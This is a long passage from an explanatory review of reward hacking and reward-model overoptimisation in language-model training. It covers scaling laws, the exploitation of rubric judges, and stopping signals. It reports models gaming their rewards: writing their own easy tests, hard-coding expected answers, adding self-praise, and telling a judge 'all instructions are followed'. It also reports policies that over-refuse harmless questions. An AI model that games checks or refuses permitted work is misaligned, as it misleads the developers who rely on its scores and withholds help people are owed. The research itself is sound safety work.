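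*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives a recent example of what looks like an accidental pattern. Policies trained with most of the weight on a learned harmlessness reward refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model gave these refusals high scores, while a second reward model, never used in training, penalised them. The first model probably learned to favour refusals in general because refusing is usually the better answer to the harmful requests in such data. The problem did not arise on another dataset, where the prompts really were harmful.

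Benchmark accuracy is still useful for ruling out bad reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models' benchmark scores with the quality of the policies trained with them. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good ones. The policies were significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts came from different sources. This fits the support-reply example, in which the classifier's accuracy depends on whose replies it scores.

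### How fast an error spreads

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes an experiment much like the support-reply example. The researchers added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. One wrote out its reasoning before answering ("thinking") and the other answered directly.

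| Training step | Responses with "absolutely", direct | Responses with "absolutely", thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The rise in log-odds accelerated, whereas the simple formula predicts a constant gain per step. For the direct version, the log-odds did not change over the first 40 steps, then grew by about 2.0 over the next 30 and 4.4 over the last 30. Sampling probably explains much of the acceleration. Each prompt received a group of eight responses, so if the word is equally likely on every prompt, it appears in about one group in five at a rate of 3% and about four in five at 19%.

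The initial rate of gaming is a poor guide to when gaming becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with a known loophole. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, and the policy could earn full reward by writing an easy test of its own. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs were gaming. Some policies that gamed more often at the start reached onset later than others. Sampling more answers per prompt made onset earlier, as expected from the arithmetic above. Training on easy problems first also tended to make it earlier, possibly because the hard problems left for the end produce few correct answers to compete with gaming ones.

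Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks the log-odds of correct and gaming answers for each prompt. The main difference from the support-reply formula is that a reward on one prompt can change behaviour on all the others. After fitting it to ten runs of a smaller model, they predicted the median onset for new training settings with an average error of 11.3%. Predicting from five real runs of the same setting gave an error of 23.5%. Log-odds therefore seem to describe the process well, provided the model includes the spread between prompts.

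The number of problems a behaviour works on may matter more than how common it is at first. In a second environment, the prompt showed a few example tests, and passing those was enough for full reward. At first, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common and programs that hard-coded the expected answers were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. One plausible reason is that hard-coding works on any problem, whereas an ordinary mistake is usually specific to one.

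Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge model to see which ones a policy would exploit. The judge gave a bonus for certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format. Across two datasets, this made eight settings. The policy gamed the reward in six of them, starting between step 68 and step 478.

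Gaming generally began earlier with features that already accompanied good answers, probably because training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever tends to come with them. Over the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and gaming by self-praise began after step 450 on both datasets. Blessings on medical questions were about equally likely in both kinds of answer, and gaming began at step 68. These results come from six runs of one 4-billion-parameter model, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

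In the other two settings, no gaming appeared during the run. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced the rewarded feature too rarely to discover it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports less gaming than expected after reinforcement learning on about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, perhaps because the Qwen 3 models tended not to apply an exploit learned on one problem to others. Deng and colleagues used Qwen 3 models too and saw gaming spread readily, but every problem in each of their environments had the same loophole. An error in a learned reward for text may be more like that shared loophole, since one reward model scores every prompt and a favoured phrase can earn extra credit on all of them.

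### What stronger models do with a faulty reward

A stronger model might be better at finding such errors, or it might be more able to score well without them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave the first systematic evidence in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, though none of it involved text. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained policies of different sizes on each reward. With five of the nine, larger policies got lower true reward.

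In one traffic task, a policy controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true aim was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller policies learned to merge smoothly. Above a certain size, policies stopped their cars on the ramp instead. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down, but it left the people on the ramp stuck. Pan and colleagues found sudden changes like this with four of the nine rewards, and call them phase transitions. A developer who had tested only the smaller policies would have had little warning of the change.

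Most of these proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even after training, so a correlation check would not have exposed their faults. The kind of fault seems to have mattered more. Larger policies did more harm under only one of the four rewards that included the right terms but weighted them wrongly, compared with four of the five that measured a substitute or covered only part of the system. In the Atari game, the proxy rewarded staying alive without shooting, and better players also scored more points, the true reward. Even there, some policies exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

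Later results on language models are more favourable to larger models. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, with a reward that strongly favoured refusing. A much larger model judged the responses, and classed 42.6% of them as gaming for a model with 2 billion parameters and 18.3% for one with 32 billion. But 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses were worse than the ones it gave before reinforcement learning.

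Correcting the reward improved results where increasing model size did not. When Yao and colleagues added credit for matching a reference answer, even the smallest model improved, by an average of 0.21 points on a ten-point scale. With the original reward, the largest model's score fell by 0.64 points.

Yao and colleagues also compared algorithms on an extreme reward, which gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. With RLOO, which compares each response with the mean of the others in its group, 67–68% of responses gamed the reward. With GRPO, the rate was 48–53% across model sizes. In the smallest model, RLOO raised the reward fastest and GRPO slowest. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which shrinks a very large score gap. This division also enlarges small gaps, so GRPO's advantage may not carry over to subtler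 errors.

Programming agents show a similar pattern. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. Nearly all models passed almost all the visible tests, but every model did worse on the hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, and giving agents more attempts did not reliably reduce it. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. The gap is a loose measure of gaming, because an agent that honestly tries to make the features work together and fails will also do worse on the hidden tests.

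These results conflict less than they seem to, because the rewards differ in how highly they can score honest behaviour. On the motorway, no policy that let its cars merge could match the average speed of one that blocked the ramp, so a better optimiser was bound to block it. A correct program passes every visible test, so a model that can write one gains nothing by cheating. In the support-reply example, if a stronger generator's honest replies scored 0.98, they would outscore the false reply instead, and each update would then lower the log-odds of the false reply by 0.03.

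How much a stronger model gains from this also depends on its tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on games with planted loopholes. Most of the models exploited the loopholes steadily more as the games became harder. Developers tend to give stronger models harder work, which could cancel out much of the benefit.

More reinforcement learning also seems to increase gaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a closely related model that had much more reinforcement learning, and finds substantially more gaming in R1-Zero on identical tasks. In the "absolutely" experiment, the thinking version used the word less often at first but came to use it often well before the direct version did.

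A reward meant to capture intent may score a convincing imitation as highly as honest work. The support classifier receives only the text of a reply, and "your refund has been issued" reads the same whether or not anyone has issued it. A stronger generator may solve more problems, but the classifier does not score it higher for doing so.

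## How far can a reward be optimised before quality falls?

Developers want to stop training just before the text starts to get worse. To find that point, they have to measure quality repeatedly as the policy changes, and human ratings are too slow and expensive for this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a large reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Nearly all later studies have also used synthetic scores, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out.

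### A large reward model plays the human

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a single proxy. The gold model scored the results but did not influence the optimisation.

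They optimised with best-of-$n$ sampling and with reinforcement learning using PPO. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's parameters. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, because adding one widened the gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward. The penalty's effect on the gold reward was much like that of stopping earlier.

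For best-of-n, the distance from the reference model follows from $n$ alone:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 10 responses gives a KL divergence of 1.4 nats from the original model, and picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. When the number of responses is already large, each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, with the starting policy's average set to zero. Two formulas fitted the results well:

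$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ describes how much quality improves per unit of distance, and $b$ describes how quickly that improvement shrinks.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $a - 2bd$, so quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, where the gain is $a^2/(4b)$. Quality returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times the KL divergence.

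Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$. The peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, and the gain is gone at 16 nats:

| Responses sampled | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

With these coefficients, sampling ten responses gives 83% of the maximum gain. A developer who overshoots by sampling 1,000 loses very little, and nobody would sample 24 million.

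For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b - b\log d$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$ and the gain there is $b\,d$. If $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at about 20 nats with a gain of 0.90, and the policy returns to its starting quality at 148 nats. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. A distance of 20 nats therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation for both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of distance, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

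Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, where the formula still fitted well. The exact form of the other formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to policies trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, had a similar error.

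### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error alone would not produce these curves. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has, on average, a gold reward 1 point above average. More optimisation would therefore keep raising the average gold reward, at half the rate of the proxy reward.

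Quality falls only if the proxy's errors get worse at high scores. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where extra length helps.

As n grows, best-of-n sampling quickly becomes more likely to select a response that the proxy reward misjudges. If the proxy is wrong only about the 5% of responses it scores highest, the highest-scoring of 14 responses comes from that 5% about half the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 comes from it 92% of the time.

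A peak is only one of the possible outcomes. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish four patterns as $n$ grows: the true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. With the customer-support classifier described earlier, the true reward falls from the start, because the reply the classifier scores highest is the only bad one.

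Their theorem is too broad because it rules out more than one turning point for any bounded true reward. Suppose the only good responses are those between the 60th and 70th percentiles of the proxy score and those in the top 1%. The chance that the highest-scoring sample is good is 11% with one sample, 16% with three, 12% with nine and 18% with twenty. The theorem holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That is a reasonable assumption for many reward models, but a developer who sees quality fall can't be sure it will keep falling.

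### What reward-model size and data change

Larger proxies could be optimised further and reached higher gold rewards. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every size, while $b$ fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in $b$ have a large effect because the peak depends on it exponentially. In the example above, reducing $b$ from 0.20 to 0.15 would move the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raise the gain from 0.90 to 1.55.

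More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same too. The experiments covered only these two sizes.

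Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the general pattern with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

### How much improvement a given distance allows

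Gao and colleagues fitted curves to data without deriving them. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out the most that any method could gain. The policy that maximises reward minus β times KL divergence has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Averaging this over the new policy's outputs, and subtracting its average over the reference model's outputs, removes $Z$ and leaves the gain:

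$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big]$$

If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest possible improvement in expected reward is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence from the reference model. Four nats therefore allow an improvement of at most 2.8 standard deviations, and doubling that takes 16 nats, so the square root of KL divergence is a natural unit. For many other reward distributions, a square-root formula gives only an upper bound.

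By the same algebra, an error in the proxy multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, relative to optimising the true reward and before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. A response that the proxy overrates by one point gets 2.7 times the weight at β = 1, 148 times at β = 0.2 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. These weights grow exponentially as the error grows or β shrinks. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss in true reward does too, but the loss can't exceed the range of the true reward, so it levels off once bad responses have most of the probability.

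The customer-support example follows this formula exactly, with $t$ updates corresponding to β = 1/$t$. After 20 updates, when about half of the replies were false, the policy had moved only 2.9 nats. With a good proxy, quality could peak well beyond that distance, so no number of nats is safe for every reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the effect of data that Gao and colleagues could not pin down. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. With $M$ comparisons, the gain $\Delta$ satisfies

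$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The limit set by $K$ is the one above. The limit set by $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and carry no information about any others. The best that a policy can do with them is to pick the best relevant response among those $2M$, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Doubling the data therefore makes only about 0.7 more nats worth spending.

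This explains why quality stops rising, but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof uses the comparisons as well as possible, so exceeding the budget increases KL divergence without raising or lowering quality. Actual reward models also score responses unlike any in their training data, and those scores can be badly wrong.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They sampled up to 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest gold reward for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, $\log M$ 99.0%, $\sqrt{M}$ 80% and $M$ 57%. The returns to data clearly diminish fast. The evidence favouring $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker, although $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicted the peaks significantly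 better for the two larger proxies.

These experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, and policy training may behave differently. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods on summarisation and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, while PPO and GRPO fell well short of it at the same KL divergence. They measured the reward being optimised, so their result shows how efficiently each method raised that reward, not whether the reward was gamed.

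### Training newer policies

Overoptimisation still occurs in recent experiments that train the policy. *GRAM* (2025) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B was trained using PPO with standard reward models, the gold reward began to fall early in training while the proxy reward kept rising.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied story writing with judge models instead of numerical reward models. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Reddit votes as the gold judge, then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its verdicts. A policy repeatedly wrote two stories, a smaller judge chose one, and training made the policy favour the chosen story. Larger judges generally led to stories that the gold judge rated higher, even when those judges were larger than the policy.

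The effect of policy size was less clear. When the smaller judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but also the earliest, around step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and smaller ones peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies did better. Gao and colleagues had compared peaks by KL divergence rather than training step, so the results don't directly conflict. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds little effect of size, with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploiting a weak judge at comparable rates.

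Accuracy on a fixed test set was again a poor predictor of policy quality. The judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced the better peak policy in seven of eight comparisons.

### What a gold model can miss

A gold model can detect only errors it doesn't share with the proxies. In the original experiment, all the reward models used the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. If the gold model overrates a confident tone, the proxies will probably learn to do the same. A policy whose text sounds more confident then scores higher on both, and the gold score may peak later than quality as human readers would judge it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people intended.

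In one of the paper's own examples, the gold model scored a wrong answer above the right one. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a rambling answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which it scored 0.55.

Raychev and colleagues found a similar problem in a much newer system. In one of their highly rated policies, 94% of the stories they checked began with the same line. Their gold judge was a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so the verdict-only judges may have done well partly because they resembled it. When a larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

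## Are written rubrics harder to game than learned scores?

When a policy opens nearly every story with the same line, the judge's verdicts don't show developers why that line was rewarded. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain or avoid, and a judge model marks each item as met or not met. Developers can then see what they are rewarding, but the judge may misapply the rubric, and the rubric may omit something important.

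### From marks to a reward

Each prompt normally has its own rubric. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge's mark $g_k$ is 1 if the criterion describes the response and 0 if it doesn't. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, Mahmoud and five colleagues at the company Scale AI turn the marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

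$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The reward is the share of the total weight that a response earns, by doing what the positive criteria describe and avoiding what the negative ones describe. Here is an invented rubric for a parent who writes that their baby has a fever:

| Criterion | Weight | Long leaflet | Two-sentence reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to get urgent care if the baby is under three months old | 5 | No | Yes |
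| Lists warning signs | 3 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | Yes | No |
| Suggests giving fluids | 2 | Yes | No |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | No | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.69** | **0.56** |

The leaflet scores higher although it omits the most important advice.

Written criteria still have advantages. A preference model has to infer from people's choices whether they wanted accuracy, length or caution, whereas a rubric writer states this directly. If a response scores surprisingly well, a developer can see which criteria earned the points and change them. Many requests also divide naturally into parts. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a request for hikes in the Ozarks that an expert split into seven questions, such as whether the response recommends five to eight hikes and whether it lists the shortest first. They trained Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta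 model, with rubrics of this kind, and the share of test prompts on which it met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%.

Experts can't write rubrics for every training prompt, so developers usually have a model write them. He et al. fine-tuned a model on thousands of expert rubrics and compared its criteria with those of experts on new prompts. Its F1 score was 0.79 (1 would mean it included every criterion the experts wrote and no others), so even a model trained for this task leaves some gaps.

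### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on medical and scientific questions with automatically generated rubrics. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on training, marked the same responses against the same criteria, so any difference in the marks came from the judges.

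Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
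| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel was rejecting nearly two thirds of the new credits. The training judge's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The policy's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, confirmed the pattern. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.316 and stayed there.

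A rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence of gaming than its level. An inconsistent judge may mark a criterion unmet at one checkpoint and met at the next, which counts as a new credit even if the policy has learned nothing. The strong judge's rate never rose, so much of its 15–21% may be ordinary error.

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 false credits and had a model sort them by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the response met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require three warning signs with an explanation of each, and the judge would accept a bare list. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response only implied, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely and accepted a related idea or the right general topic.

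The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. Training seems to have produced more of the same errors rather than new kinds. The judges were already instructed to fail any criterion with an unmet part, so clearer instructions alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

A policy can also learn to address the judge directly, even without reasoning about the judge. He and colleagues found responses that misled the judge into giving high marks with claims such as "all instructions are followed".

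Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge and measured how much damage such habits do. In one setting, responses containing self-praise earned a bonus of 0.5. Training with this bonus left the model worse than it started on two tests. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, a policy trained without the bonus scored 47.4, and the policy trained with it scored 36.1. On a test of instruction following, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7.

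A general benchmark might not have shown the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers, the self-praising policy trained on instruction following scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge has similar preferences. Because they planted the bias, their results show how much damage such a bias can do, but not how often real judges have one this strong.

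### When the rubric leaves something out

A policy can also get a perfect score from a judge that makes no serious mistake. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write synthetic biomedical abstracts with eight requested attributes, including the research area, the organism and the kind of sample. Another model read each abstract, and the reward was the share of attributes that matched the request. One output, a single sentence about synaptic plasticity in fruit-fly larvae, scored 8 out of 8, although the real abstracts average about 300 tokens. One requested attribute was that the text mention no specific disease, which a single sentence can easily satisfy.

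None of the eight attributes required the text to be an abstract. As the text matched the requested attributes more closely, its measured similarity to real abstracts collapsed. Hu and colleagues largely prevented this by also training the model to imitate the best-scoring samples from its earlier version.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a less obvious case in their medical run with the strong judge. They compared the final policy with the original model on 500 prompts. The panel models preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without a rubric.

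Without the rubric, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Overall quality fell from 4.91 to 3.89. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The likely explanation is what the rubrics rewarded. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. For specific facts, it rose from 21.1% to 33.7%, presumably because facts are harder to add than disclaimers.

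Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong or padded. Whether answers get longer or shorter depends on which behaviour earns marks most easily. Mahmoud and colleagues' answers became nearly three times as long, while Hu and colleagues' abstracts shrank to a sentence. A length penalty might have helped the first policy but would have made the second worse.

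A stronger judge reduced the damage in these runs but didn't eliminate it. In science, overall quality fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

The evidence for the reversal has weaknesses. The judges that worked without a rubric still had instructions, including one to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This instruction is sensible, but it favours the original model's style. The panel's marks are also not clearly better than the strong training judge's. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' marks with those of medical and scientific experts, panel members had F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100, and the strong judge had 80. So when the panel rejects a credit that the strong judge gave, the panel may be wrong.

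The link between inclusion criteria and worse answers is only a correlation, since the researchers did not train a policy on more balanced rubrics. They also ran each configuration only once, so some differences could be due to chance. Because they did not train a policy on a learned preference score, the study shows how rubrics fail but not whether they fail sooner or later than a reward model would.

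### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Consulting three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that the policy had stopped improving. They put the rubric $C$ into the prompt and had the policy write ten responses. They then compared how probable the same policy found each response without the rubric and with it:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{average}\;\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,C)}{\text{number of tokens in }y}$$

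Δ is normally negative because the policy is less likely to write these responses without the rubric. As Δ approaches zero, the policy's responses without the rubric become more like its responses with it.

Responses written with the rubric in the prompt make a good target. In medicine, the panel gave the original model 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak judge raised the score without the rubric to only 0.38.

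In all four runs, Δ closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak judge it was not useful for detecting when the panel's score began to fall. However, the panel's score fell only slightly after its peak. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three policy sizes, stopping at Δ's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45–1.81% when following the training judge.

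The signal can't detect problems that the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ kept improving until the end, yet judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers to the final policy's. A policy can become very good at writing what the rubric rewards while its answers get worse in other ways.

### Adding up the marks

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides some of the missing causal evidence. It reproduces the reversal in medicine with Qwen3-4B and a larger version, using three runs for each main method. It attributes much of the reversal to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for missing the crucial decision by earning easier points elsewhere, as the fever leaflet did.

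The researchers first tested the reward without training anything, by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing the answer changed it.

They then trained policies with the same criteria but different ways of combining the marks. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on broader criteria that doctors wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

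| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped, so length alone does not explain the fall. The data did not cause it either, since a model trained only to imitate the dataset's example answers reached an appropriateness of 66.3.

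Grouping means that a set of criteria earns credit only if the response satisfies all of them. If $q_i$ is 1 when the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, a group $I$ earns its combined weight multiplied by

$$\prod_{i\in I} q_i$$

In the fever example, suppose urgent care and warning signs form one group, temperature and fluids another, and aspirin a third. The leaflet's reward then falls from 0.69 to 0.50. Adding the urgent-care advice would now raise the reward by 0.50 instead of 0.31, so the incentive to include it is stronger. But the leaflet still scores higher than the two-sentence reply, which drops to 0.25 because it lists no warning signs.

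ProRubric groups the criteria into two to five parts that follow the stages of a medical consultation. It rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Removing these conditions lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

Changing how the marks combine recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 points lost in training. This is strong evidence that adding up the marks is part of the problem, but the best version was still 17 points below the original model. Its answers ran to about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, because marks are still added across groups and extra material can still earn credit. Criteria missing from the rubric could account for much of the remaining loss. Both explanations can be true, since a policy pads its answers when padding earns points and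 no criterion penalises it.

The reversal also depends on the subject. In creative and other writing tasks, two judge models that saw no rubric almost always preferred the policy trained on a weighted sum. In science, one of the judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred the original model in 1.2% of pairs, while the other, GPT-5.6-luna, preferred it in 90.3%. When judges disagree this much, one judge's preference is weak evidence that training helped or harmed.

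He and colleagues gave a reward of 1 only when a response met every criterion, rather than summing scores across criteria. The resulting model fully satisfied 58.1% of test prompts, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the fraction of criteria met. The test counted only complete successes, so it favoured the stricter reward. Strict rewards can also provide less training signal. When ProRubric merged everything into a single group, about two thirds of the sets of responses sampled for a prompt received identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from them.

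### Adding criteria against known tricks

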